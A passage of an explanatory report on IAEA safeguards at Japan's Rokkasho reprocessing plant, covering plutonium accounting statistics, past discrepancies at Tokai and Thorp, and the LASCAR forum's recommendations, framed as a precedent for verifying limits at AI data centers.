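# Unattended monitoring at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant and its lessons for AI data centers

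## How the Rokkasho plant works and what inspectors must show

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is in Aomori Prefecture, at the northern end of Japan's main island. Its owner and operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), designed it to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year from nuclear power stations, separating out plutonium and uranium that can be reused in new fuel. Because separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb, Japan has accepted safeguards on the plant, which are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses to check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA has to verify a plant that it cannot stop, cannot empty whenever it wants a count, and mostly cannot see into. How can it do that, and how much confidence does the result deserve?

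The plant has still not begun commercial operation. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects construction to finish in the fiscal year ending in March 2027. JNFL's current plan schedules the first 70 tonnes of fuel for between October 2027 and March 2028, according to *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026).

Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI look to precedents like Rokkasho because inspectors checking compliance with a limit on training or running very large models would have to do so inside someone else's working data center, whose owner has secrets to protect and does not want to halt the machines. At Rokkasho, an international inspectorate, a government and a company tried to build continuous monitoring into an industrial plant, and their effort is well documented.

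### The path of the material

JNFL uses the same technology as the French plant at La Hague, according to the trade site World Energy. Spent fuel arrives in thick-walled, shielded containers called casks. Cranes lift the fuel assemblies out under water and set them in storage ponds, where the water cools them and absorbs their radiation. Accounting is easy at this stage because each assembly is a separate object with a number on it, which an inspector can count.

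Fuel assemblies can be counted only until they reach the shear. A crane tilts each assembly into this machine, which chops it into short lengths that drop into hot nitric acid. The acid dissolves the fuel and leaves the metal tubes that held it, called hulls, which go into drums as waste. From then until the end of the process, the plutonium is part of a liquid or a powder, so the amount has to be measured. Specialists call such a plant a bulk-handling facility.

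After the operator removes fine particles from the liquid, it flows into the input accountability tank. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a US-sponsored history of the project, identifies this tank as the place where a reprocessing plant makes its first high-accuracy measurement. The operator and inspectors calculate the amount of plutonium by multiplying the volume of liquid in the tank by the plutonium concentration in a sample. Until then, the only plutonium figure is the power station's, which is calculated from what happened to the fuel in the reactor. The two figures tend to differ, and the gap is called the shipper/receiver difference.

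The solution then passes through tall columns where it meets an organic solvent. Uranium and plutonium move into the solvent, while the fission products, which account for most of the radioactivity, stay in the acid. Later stages separate the plutonium from the uranium and purify both. An evaporator concentrates the plutonium solution. The liquid in the columns and evaporator is moving, and its amount varies with operating conditions, so it is hard to take an inventory at a given time.

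In the conversion building, JNFL mixes the plutonium solution with uranium solution and turns the mixture into a powder of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide (MOX), so the plant never ships pure plutonium oxide. The mixing adds only limited protection, because a chemist can separate the two metals again, and the IAEA sets the same deadlines for MOX as for plutonium alone. JNFL stores the powder in canisters, which inspectors can again count as individual items, until it can go to a fuel fabrication plant. JNFL expects that plant to deliver its first fuel in fiscal 2030.

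Waste leaves as drums of hulls, crates of lightly contaminated rubbish, and acid containing the fission products, which JNFL melts into glass and seals in canisters. All of these can contain some plutonium. Inspectors have to care about even small amounts because a waste drum could carry diverted plutonium out of the building, and because the IAEA can end safeguards on waste only when the plutonium in it has become, in Ehinger and Johnson's phrase, "practically irretrievable".

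Nobody enters most of the process areas. The fission products in spent fuel would give an unshielded person a fatal dose within minutes, so the shear, the dissolver and the first extraction stages stand in cells behind thick concrete, and staff run them from control rooms. JNFL closed the cells permanently before operation, and the insides have been contaminated since it began testing with real spent fuel in 2006. Later in the process, where the fission products are gone, the radiation is weaker, but plutonium is very dangerous to inhale, so the equipment sits in sealed enclosures. Inspectors therefore learn about the process from gauges, detectors, samples and cameras, and from what earlier inspectors recorded before the cells closed.

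### What the IAEA has to establish

Verification starts with the operator declaration, JNFL's formal statement of what it holds, what it has moved and what it plans to do. According to the *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, an operator sends its accounts to the regulator, a technical body checks and formats them, and the foreign ministry forwards them to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the declaration with their own data, which is much easier than working out how much plutonium a plant contains without a declaration.

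The accounts are divided into material balance areas, parts of the plant for which the operator measures everything that enters and leaves and can establish what is inside. Opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments gives the amount that should be there. The difference between that and the amount measured is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. It is almost never exactly zero, and an innocent cause can be hard to find. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so nobody measured the plutonium in undissolved specks of fuel. Inspectors thought that these specks contributed to the shipper/receiver difference in the first balance area. The specks then travelled into the second area and ended up in the high-level waste, where they added to the MUF. Ehinger and Johnson say the quantities were certainly very small and virtually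 impossible to pin down.

The IAEA measures missing material against the significant quantity, the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. JNFL plans to recover 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from 400 tonnes of fuel, or 8 kg per tonne, so each tonne of fuel sheared contains about one significant quantity. At the plant's full capacity of 800 tonnes a year, that is about 800 significant quantities. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's rounder figure of about 8 tonnes of plutonium in 800 tonnes of fuel gives about 1,000.

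The IAEA sets a timeliness goal, the longest time that should pass before it detects a diversion, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon component. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and MOX, and three months for plutonium still in spent fuel. At full capacity, between 65 and 85 significant quantities would pass through Rokkasho in an average month. An operator can wash out a large plant for a full physical inventory perhaps once a year, so inspectors must otherwise verify the inventory while the process is full and running.

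Measuring everything again every month would be impractical, and much of the system exists to avoid it. Containment and surveillance uses seals, cameras and radiation monitors to detect whether anyone has moved or touched material or equipment. It lets inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that something they verified earlier has not changed since. If a canister's contents have been verified and its seal is intact, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. If the seal is broken or a camera was down at a critical time, they have to measure again, which may be impossible for a pipe inside a closed cell.

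Accurate material accounts would not be enough, because a state could also misuse the plant, for example by running undeclared fuel through it. Ehinger and Johnson write that it was always recognized that the available measurements could not reliably detect, on statistical grounds, the loss of one significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. The IAEA therefore set a second goal at Rokkasho, called "Operations as Declared", which was to show that the tanks fill and empty, the fuel moves and the waste comes out as JNFL said they would.

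### Three parties with different aims

The IAEA wants to reach its conclusion independently, with few people, and be able to defend it to its member states. Rokkasho's remoteness made it more pressing to limit staff. Ehinger and Johnson point out that the agency might have relied more on inspectors in person if the plant had been within easy reach of Vienna, but it moved towards unattended instruments because Rokkasho was remote.

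Japan's own state inspectorate consists of the Japan Safeguards Office, which is part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and the Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation that does most of the routine inspecting. In fiscal 2018 the center had about 160 staff and a budget of 3.1 billion yen, most of it from the government. Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, which obliges it to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The government also wants other countries to believe that its nuclear activities are peaceful. Its stated principle is to hold no plutonium without a specified use, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority notes that the IAEA has concluded every year, starting with 2003, that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities.

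IAEA and Japanese inspectors meet daily at Rokkasho and share a laboratory. Yet the IAEA cannot treat the Japanese inspectors simply as colleagues, since safeguards exist to detect diversion by a state, and these inspectors work for that state. Ehinger and Johnson's list of security requirements says the IAEA needs assurance that the state cannot collaborate with the operator and use its knowledge of the instruments to defeat them. This requirement makes sense even if nobody suspects Japan, because an arrangement that works only if the host government is honest would verify very little.

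JNFL wants to run a commercial plant on schedule and keep its process information confidential. Inspection works against both aims, and Ehinger and Johnson expect the operator to supply the largest share of the money and staff it requires. JNFL is also under pressure from the power companies, which need somewhere to send their spent fuel. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*, cites an industry estimate that the cooling pools at three power stations will be full within five years. The utilities have lent JNFL about 120 staff to help finish the plant, according to the industry body JAIF.

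### From short campaigns to continuous flow

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State, after the United States volunteered two batches of fuel as a test. West Valley was a commercial business that worked in short campaigns. After each one, it had to report to the customer how much material it had recovered, because payment depended on it. Customers often sent agents to watch the measurements, and some took samples to independent laboratories. The IAEA adopted this method. Its inspectors stayed near the plant throughout a campaign, came in for the important measurements, and mostly wrote down readings from the operator's own instruments.

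*Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) explains that short campaigns suited inspectors because the process ran down or the operator washed it out from time to time, leaving so little in the pipes that an inventory was fairly easy to take. Inspectors lost this advantage at larger plants. Barnwell, which American companies had built by the late 1970s, was designed to process 5 tonnes a day for 200 to 250 days a year, or at least 1,000 tonnes annually. A plant of that size presumably has to keep running to repay what it cost, and every wash-out means lost production. Barnwell never operated commercially, because a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, but American laboratories used the site to develop safeguards instruments until it closed in 1983.

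The IAEA got its first real experience of continuous operation at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990. The plant handled around 30 tonnes of fuel a year and produced some 300 kg of plutonium, fewer than 40 significant quantities. Even so, inspectors had to be on duty or on call at all hours. Karlsruhe recorded its tank levels with pens on paper strips, so an inspector could see at a glance what the process was doing. Ehinger and Johnson consider it more transparent, for safeguards purposes, than modern plants with digital databases. Inspectors copied out events from the strips for 25 tanks and used them on several occasions to settle a discrepancy. The data came from the operator and had no protection against tampering, but inspectors could give them some weight because it would have been laborious to fake many recorders by hand so that they all agreed.

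Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, started up in 1978 with a throughput of around 100 tonnes a year. The IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three shifts and sent more for the monthly inventory. From 1978 to 1981, France, Japan, the United States and the IAEA used the plant for a joint trial of new techniques, the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Experiment (TASTEX), which covered much of what later went into Rokkasho. Electronic pressure gauges replaced water manometers for measuring volume. The participants explored an X-ray method for measuring plutonium concentrations and worked on continuous tank monitoring. They also worked on near-real-time accountancy, which means calculating the material balance often, without emptying the plant, and testing the series of results for losses.

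Studies of near-real-time accountancy at Tokai began in 1978, but inspectors did not start using it in the finished plant until 1991. In 1987 the IAEA opened an improvement plan for the plant, which initially had 28 items and took about ten years. According to Johnson and Ehinger, the plan showed that the agency did not understand the plant's operations well enough, that safeguards had not been a priority for those who built and ran it, and that the IAEA had little or no say in the early design. They describe the first attempts at retrofitting as either unusable or inadequate.

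Tokai's original tank instruments could not send data to a computer, so new systems had to be installed later. Ehinger and Johnson judge it nearly impossible to run secure data lines through a finished plant. The parties considered a sampling system that could work without an inspector present but rejected it as too intrusive and too expensive. The IAEA also urged the operator to set the hulls in cement so that safeguards on them could end. This was not done, and the hulls stayed under safeguards even though they had been removed from the accounting records as waste.

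The operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), presents the same plan as a success in *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency*. JAEA reports that it added tamper detection to the tank monitors, extended the monitoring to the input accountability tank, and worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on an unattended neutron detector for the hulls. Both accounts can be right. Retrofitting did improve Tokai's safeguards, but it took decades, and some improvements would have cost more than the parties were willing to pay.

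Part of the trouble at Tokai was that, when the plant was new, the rules required an operator to send the IAEA its design information only six months before start-up, when the walls were up and commissioning was probably under way. Ehinger and Johnson conclude from Tokai that the parties should talk early enough to design safeguards together with the plant, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority likewise counts the early supply of design information for Rokkasho as good practice. Both judgments come from people who took part, and there are no two otherwise identical plants on which to test them. At Rokkasho, though, the parties had little choice but to start early, because the plant was to handle eight times as much fuel as Tokai and some 27 times as much as Karlsruhe, and the IAEA had no model for a plant of that size. The agency began work on Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction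 started and the same year it opened the improvement plan at Tokai.

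## What material accounting can and cannot detect at high throughput

The IAEA's chance of noticing a loss at Rokkasho depends first on how accurately JNFL and the inspectors can measure up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. For each area and accounting period, the equation for material unaccounted for is:

MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

Measurement errors make MUF scatter around zero even when no material has been diverted, and its standard deviation measures the spread. If the errors are normally distributed, MUF falls within one standard deviation of the true loss about two-thirds of the time.

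Some errors are random and differ from one measurement to the next, for instance because the liquid in a tank was not perfectly mixed when the operator took a sample. Others are systematic. If someone calibrated the tank wrongly, every batch that passes through it gets the same error. Random errors partly cancel over many batches, while systematic errors add up. For n batches of m kilograms each, with a relative random error r and a relative systematic error s, the standard deviation of the total is:

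σ = √(n·(r·m)² + (n·s·m)²)

Suppose 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through the input accountability tank each year in 250 batches of 32 kg. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), European specialists set laboratories a target of 0.6% random and 0.3% systematic error for measuring the plutonium concentration in such a tank with X-rays. At those levels, random errors contribute about 3 kg to the standard deviation for the year, and the systematic error contributes 24 kg. Dividing the same plutonium into more batches would reduce the random contribution but not the systematic one.

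### The smallest detectable loss in a year

Suppose JNFL closes one balance a year for the whole plant, covering 8,000 kg of plutonium, and all the errors together have a standard deviation of 1% of that amount, or 80 kg. Inspectors treat MUF as a possible diversion when it exceeds an alarm level. By convention, they set that level so that 5% of years without a diversion produce a false alarm, which puts it at 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A true loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because errors lower the measured figure as often as they raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 132 kg larger, for a total of 3.3 standard deviations, or about 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

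Smaller losses can also trigger the alarm, but not reliably. The chance is about 26% for a loss of 80 kg and about 6% for a loss of 8 kg. Even with no loss, the alarm would sound in 5% of years.

Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument against the IAEA in 1990. Lyman (2005) reports in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that Miller used the IAEA's figure of 1% for the expected error at reprocessing plants and calculated a detectable loss of 246 kg at Rokkasho. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment used the same 1% but got 211 kg because it assumed a lower plutonium throughput. Its assumption that the fuel contained 0.8% plutonium gives 6,400 kg a year, while Miller's result implies about 7,500 kg.

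The 1% figure deserves more scrutiny than the throughput because it is a general expectation, not a measurement of Rokkasho. Lyman notes that the IAEA still used it in 2001. James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated its research on reprocessing safeguards, thought it was out of date. In *Physics and Society* (1990), he cited estimates of 0.2% to 0.4% and took 0.3% as a fair guess. The designers of Thorp, a large British plant at Sellafield, hoped to close the yearly balance to within 6.7 kg after a wash-out. But IAEA specialists reported in 1993 that biases of more than 1%, about ten times the target, persisted in measurements of solutions. The table shows how much the figure matters, still assuming 8,000 kg a year and one balance.

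| Error in the yearly balance | Standard deviation | Loss detected with 95% probability | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
| 0.3% | 24 kg | 79 kg | 10 |
| 0.1% | 8 kg | 26 kg | 3.3 |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1 |

To detect the loss of one significant quantity, the balance would have to be accurate to 0.03%. The best chemical method at the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna could reach 0.05% to 0.1% for the analysis of a sample alone. The balance also contains errors from tank volumes, sampling and waste. Miller's conclusion about yearly accounting therefore holds even with the most optimistic of these figures. Lovett, who believed reprocessing safeguards could be made effective, also thought a single yearly balance could "probably not" account for 8,000 kg to within 8 kg.

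Accepting more false alarms would not be enough either, although Lyman recommends it given the stricter attitude to security after the attacks of September 2001. An alarm that sounded whenever MUF was above zero would sound in half of all years when no material was lost. Even then, with a 1% error, a loss would have to reach 132 kg to have a 95% chance of detection.

For years the IAEA dealt with the problem by relaxing the goal. It required a balance to reveal a loss of 8 kg or 3.3% of annual throughput, whichever was larger, which came to 250 kg for a plant that processed four tonnes of fuel a day. Lovett compared the inspectors to bank examiners. The inspectors checked the operator's figures for falsifications as small as 8 kg, although honest accounts were accurate only to within 250 kg. He also reported that the IAEA decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten the figure because that would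 penalize operators for measuring well. The agency's revised criteria of 1991 dropped the figure. Lyman suspects that this helped to hide how poor conventional accounting was, though it could also be seen as a step towards stricter standards.

### Closing the balance more often

Shorter accounting periods help because less plutonium passes through the plant in each one. With 667 kg a month and the same 1% error, the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to 22 kg, a little under three significant quantities. Inspectors would also learn of a loss within weeks. These figures assume that JNFL can measure the plutonium inside the running plant without adding any error.

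A patient diverter could still stay below the monthly limit. If someone removed 5 kg a month, the plant would lose 60 kg in a year, or 7.5 significant quantities. Inspectors can add up the twelve monthly results. If the monthly errors are random and independent, the sum has a standard deviation of about 23 kg, and the inspectors have a better than 80% chance of detecting the 60 kg loss. If the errors are systematic, the standard deviation is 80 kg again and the chance drops below 20%. An input measurement that always read 0.75% low would hide the loss completely, because it would take 5 kg off MUF every month. Closing the balance weekly with the same instrument would not expose it.

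Annual accounting gives no protection either. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from the Tokyo anti-nuclear group CNIC, points out that a MUF below one significant quantity every year can add up to more than one over several years.

Near-real-time accountancy tries to achieve both speed and sensitivity by taking frequent balances. It begins with a cut-off time, the moment to which all the inventory figures refer. At Rokkasho the cut-off comes when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can verify. This is possible at large plants because they have big buffer tanks between the process stages. At Thorp, up to 600 kg of plutonium could be in process at once, and more than 80% of it might be in the buffer and accountability tanks. The tank instruments measure volume continuously, but someone has to analyse a sample to determine the plutonium concentration.

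The operator then has to estimate what it cannot measure. Extraction columns and evaporators may hold about a tenth of the plutonium in process. JNFL built scale models of the columns and the plutonium evaporator to develop and test formulas for this amount. Johnson and Ehinger praise this work but say that the plutonium held in the pipes is harder to determine. A constant error in such an estimate does little harm. If a formula always gives 3 kg too much, the excess appears in both the opening and the closing inventory and cancels out. But an error that changes with operating conditions makes MUF rise or fall even when no plutonium has left the plant.

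Once JNFL has an inventory, it can calculate MUF for the period and add it to the series. Without a loss, the running total of MUF should wander away from zero in proportion to the square root of the number of balances. A steady loss makes it grow in proportion to the number itself, so over time the loss should stand out from the random errors. Many specialists favour Page's test, which looks for a change in the slope of the running total. In its usual form, the statistician keeps a score:

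S(new) = the larger of 0 and S(old) + x − k

Here x is the latest MUF minus the value predicted from earlier balances, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary scatter. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen limit. A small k makes the test better at detecting slow losses and a large k makes it better at detecting sudden ones, so no single value is best for both.

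The test can account for systematic errors only if the statistician knows what they are. The operator therefore needs a baseline of the plant's normal bias, drawn from a long run of balances during a period when everyone is sure that no material is being diverted. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that an operator could deliberately spoil the baseline by adding and removing material at random, making the normal scatter look wider than it was. The IAEA planned to compare each plant's figures with the target values and with those of similar plants, but there were very few similar plants. A baseline also cannot reveal a diversion that was already under way when it began, and later instrument drift can look like a loss or conceal one.

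Published estimates of the method's performance come from calculations rather than from operating a large plant. Lovett cites a calculation that, with the traditional 1% error, the method could detect a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg spread over a year. The figure for the year-long loss is about a tenth of Miller's, but it is still three significant quantities. Lovett argued that a 0.3% error should make the 8 kg goal achievable, but admitted that the result cannot strictly be scaled down this way. Others put the remaining uncertainty at 15 to 30 kg.

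### What happened when operators tried it

At Tokai, inspectors found that the reliability of the calculations depended on how well the operator knew its own errors. Ehinger and Johnson call the lack of reliable error figures a major problem there. The test misses real losses if the assumed errors are too large and produces constant false alarms if they are too small. The software was also awkward to use, and inspectors regularly had to interpret the results and follow them up.

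At Rokkasho, JNFL's automatic sampling system cannot take samples from many tanks at once, and someone has to program it well in advance. At the monthly cut-off, inspectors could not get enough random samples to verify the inventory statistically. They therefore planned to check it about every ten days, with fewer samples each time. JNFL planned and simulated the procedure extensively, but Ehinger and Johnson say that the system was still too inflexible to meet the IAEA's need for simultaneous samples.

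If every ten-day check also closed a material balance, about 220 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant between checks. A 1% error on that amount is 2.2 kg, so the detectable loss would be a little over 7 kg, just within the goal. But the inventory measurements also have errors. Thorp's designers expected to measure the plutonium in process to within about 2 kg. An error of that size at each end of the period raises the detectable loss to about 12 kg. Frequent balances could therefore bring the smallest detectable sudden diversion close to the goal, but a slow diversion would remain much harder to detect.

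In 2001 BNFL, which operated Thorp, and the European inspectorate Euratom described near-real-time accountancy at the plant as fully operational. In 2005 BNFL disclosed a leak in a pipe feeding one of the two input accountability tanks. The leak had released 83 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, almost 24 significant quantities. BNFL's safeguards staff were the first to notice something wrong, when the shipper/receiver difference looked odd eight months after the leak began, and they needed another month to be certain of a leak. BNFL then said that its accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time, and Lyman concludes that the 2001 claim had been a bluff.

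The leak is weaker evidence against the statistical method than he suggests. The solution escaped before it reached the input accountability tank, so a balance starting at that tank would not have included it. Only the power stations' figures showed how much should have arrived. Still, inspectors care about the whole plant, and neither BNFL nor, apparently, Euratom noticed a very large loss for most of a year.

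### Two discrepancies at Tokai

Japan's experience shows that a discrepancy can remain unresolved for a long time even when nobody has found any sign of diversion. In January 2003 the government acknowledged that the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the power stations were estimated to have sent. That is almost 26 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium estimated to have passed through the plant. This cumulative shipper/receiver difference is distinct from the MUF inside the process.

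A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg of the 206 kg gap to high-level liquid waste, 12 kg to the hulls and 29 kg to the decay of plutonium into americium, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely, because plutonium in hulls and waste is so hard to measure. If the figures are right, most of the gap came from incomplete bookkeeping. The remaining 59 kg is a little under 1% of the plutonium processed, which is about as much as one would expect from the IAEA's standard error, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. Old records from Tokai later revealed biases specific to each type of reactor, and the IAEA developed a way to evaluate the difference without the power stations' calculations.

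The other case was a MOX fuel plant on the same site. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operator, PNC, noticed that unusually large amounts of powder were sticking to equipment inside sealed enclosures. PNC and Los Alamos National Laboratory designed detectors to measure the powder in place, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg, according to Lyman; the anti-nuclear information service WISE gives 70 kg. A 15% uncertainty on 69 kg is about 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was probably still in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken a significant quantity.

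The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the enclosures, recover the powder and analyse it. PNC refused until an American group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public in 1994. Japanese officials insisted that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residues that April. PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out or replaced the equipment for $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

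The clean-up suggests that the officials had been broadly right about where the plutonium was. But the IAEA needed independent evidence, and got it only after a public controversy and a long shutdown. Rokkasho also turns plutonium into MOX powder, so it could develop the same problem. Taking the conversion equipment apart to resolve a dispute over a few kilograms would be a drastic step.

### How far other measures answer the critics

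Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by whether they met the IAEA's detection goals. The standard agreement between the IAEA and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports him, since it defines the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The agency's former project staff concede his main technical point, and Johnson and Ehinger write that continuous monitoring of the process therefore became the "center piece" of safeguards at Rokkasho, within a wider programme of added measures.

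Their answer makes sense because a diverter has to physically remove the plutonium as well as defeat the accounts. The Office of Technology Assessment cites estimates that obtaining 8 kg of plutonium would take about 4,000 litres of liquid from the dissolver, 800 litres from the last extraction stage, or 30 to 40 litres from the evaporator. Nobody could easily take 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive acid out of a shielded cell without leaving traces in the tank records. Someone who diverted it slowly would give the inspectors another chance to notice with each removal. The 30 to 40 litres from the evaporator would fit in two jerrycans, so monitoring has to be most sensitive where the solution is most concentrated.

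Inspectors can also check whether the process is running as declared, which doesn't require measuring plutonium more accurately. At Rokkasho they follow neptunium, another element in the spent fuel. JNFL declares how much neptunium should go into each product and waste stream, and an unexpected amount would suggest that JNFL was running the process differently.

These measures still leave gaps. More than 1,000 pipes and other lines pass through the shielding of a large reprocessing plant, and IAEA experts conceded that inspecting the design could never completely rule out a hidden route. The tank instruments also supply data for the accounts, so a false reading could mislead inspectors in both the accounting and the monitoring. The most serious gap is that nobody has a good way to quantify the benefit of these measures. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that measurement accuracy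 alone understates the effectiveness of safeguards as a whole, but that the contribution of the other methods is very difficult to quantify. Johnson and Ehinger say that monitoring the whole plant from end to end provides the assurance needed, but they give no probability of detecting an 8 kg loss. Lyman had found no report on Rokkasho claiming that it could meet the detection goals.

The reply to Miller therefore relies partly on a different standard. Inspectors can make diversion much harder and riskier even if they cannot promise a 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. Whether that is good enough depends on how much one trusts their judgment about routes and operating patterns, and on how the operator behaves. Members of the team that developed the Rokkasho approach named "the open and full cooperation between all parties" as the main reason for its success. Lyman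 infers that the same system would probably fail in a hostile state. His point applies especially to near-real-time accountancy, because the operator supplies the inventory estimates and error figures and runs the plant during the baseline period.

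## The LASCAR forum and the choice of a safeguards approach

When Miller published his calculation in 1990, the IAEA had already been discussing large reprocessing plants for two years with five governments and some of the companies that ran them. They met in the Large Scale Reprocessing Plant Safeguards (LASCAR) forum. The forum's advice shaped much of what the IAEA later did at Rokkasho, and its members were more optimistic than Miller.

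### Japan's offer and the forum's members

In 1987 the Japanese government offered the IAEA money on top of its regular budget. Kurihara explains in *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* that the money was for a detailed review of the available technology, to give the agency a basis for designing safeguards for large plants. Ehinger and Johnson write that other countries doubted the IAEA could safeguard a plant the size of Rokkasho. The agency would also have struggled to pay for the review on its own, because its member states had allowed its budget no real growth since 1985.

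Japan had another reason to want those doubts settled. In March 1987, *Air transport of plutonium obtained by the Japanese from nuclear fuel* (Leventhal, Hoenig and Kuperman, 1987) reported that the Reagan administration had negotiated a new nuclear agreement that would give Japan advance approval to reprocess American-controlled fuel for 30 years. A public argument about whether anyone could verify Japanese reprocessing would have come at an awkward time, although no direct evidence shows that the agreement prompted the offer.

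The forum's members were France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the IAEA and Euratom. The Office of Technology Assessment links the forum to four plants: UP3 at La Hague, Thorp, a 500-tonne plant planned at Wackersdorf in Germany, and Rokkasho. Germany cancelled the Wackersdorf plant. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige them to accept IAEA safeguards, and they voluntarily opened only parts of their plants to them. Rokkasho was therefore the only one of the four that the IAEA would have to safeguard in full.

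*A Progress Report on LASCAR* (Jennekens and Someya, 1990) states that the forum's members included reprocessing plant operators. A minister told Parliament that the United Kingdom typically sent two people from industry and one from the trade department (Hansard, 1992).

*Safeguards in the chemical separation area of a reprocessing plant* (1991), a paper from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), describes the forum's two levels. Senior officials met once a year to set the general direction, with the host country in the chair. Working groups met twice a year under permanent chairmen and did the detailed studies. Group 2B, for instance, had a British chairman and covered everything between the input accountability measurement and the measurement of the final products, including the extraction columns and evaporators.

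More than 50 experts took part in the forum, which held 19 sessions, five of them plenaries, over four years and finished in May 1992. The first meeting was in Tokyo in October 1988, and a later one was at Sellafield, BNFL's site. Members exchanged information on the understanding that it would stay confidential (Hansard, 1989). A British minister later said that what the IAEA learned about safeguards at reprocessing plants was either commercially sensitive or had security implications (Hansard, 1990). The forum sent no report to the 1990 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its work was unfinished. By 1995 its only public document was a booklet, the IAEA's *Report of the Lascar Forum* (1992). Outsiders can therefore learn what the forum recommended, but not who argued for what or which proposals it rejected.

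### Seven recommendations and the problems behind them

The forum's first recommendation was that the operator and the state submit design information early, so that the parties could discuss equipment and the IAEA could estimate the staff and money it would need. At Tokai, the IAEA had received this information too late to influence the building. At least one operator, BNFL, already agreed with the recommendation. Foulkes (1991) wrote in *Safeguards by Design* that BNFL had more than ten years' experience of designing for safeguards, most recently at Thorp, and had put the requirement into its company policy manual.

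On accounting, the forum needed a way to meet the one-month deadline at a plant that could not stop for monthly wash-outs. One existing method, the running book inventory, subtracts measured outputs from measured inputs and checks that the result stays within set limits. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that this suited an older plant at La Hague, where material passed through in two days to a week and the plant never held much of it. At Rokkasho, large buffer tanks allow the inventory to vary widely, so inspectors also have to measure what is in the process. The forum recommended techniques such as near-real-time accountancy, but said measurements had to become more accurate.

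Specialists had also considered dividing plants into more material balance areas, which would show more precisely where a loss had occurred. But each extra area means another set of reports for the operator, the state and the IAEA. By the mid-1990s, specialists preferred to give inspectors more data from inside the process. The forum's advice to use unattended process monitoring fitted this approach.

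The forum's third recommendation, on containment and surveillance, was meant to spare inspectors from measuring the same material again. The forum wanted independent seals and cameras wherever possible, particularly in stores, and two separate devices on material that was hard to reach. As a hypothetical example, if a single device is out of action 2% of the time, inspectors lose their evidence for about a week each year, but adding a second device whose failures are unrelated cuts that to about three and a half hours.

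Forum members preferred instruments that belonged to the inspectors, but accepted that limited space and money ruled out duplicating every instrument in the plant. Inspectors could therefore use the operator's instruments if these had authentication, meaning measures to show that the data came from the stated sensor and that nobody had altered, removed or replaced them. Sharing instruments saved much less than the forum had hoped.

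The forum recommended computerising data collection because inspectors could not copy out hundreds of instrument signals by hand, the way they had for a few tanks at Karlsruhe. It advised a distributed system and also wanted inspectors to have access to the operator's accounting system.

An on-site laboratory would save the cost of sending samples to Austria and give results sooner, which matters when the deadline is one month. The IAEA and Japan have run one together at Rokkasho since 2005, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. In its seventh and vaguest recommendation, the forum left it to the IAEA, the state and the operator to decide what further research they needed.

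According to Kurihara, the forum's main conclusion was that "there is a wide range of techniques available" for effective safeguards at the large commercial plants expected in the 1990s. This was true in the sense that most of the techniques existed in some form, but nobody had shown that together they could meet the IAEA's detection goals at 800 tonnes a year. A year later, Thomas Shea and colleagues wrote in *Safeguarding reprocessing plants* (1993) that it would take "extensive effort" to safeguard the new large plants with the measures then in use. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1995 that the IAEA had not proven near-real-time accountancy at that scale. The forum's conclusion is better read as a judgment that the problem was worth working on than as evidence that anyone had solved it.

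### From a list of techniques to a plan

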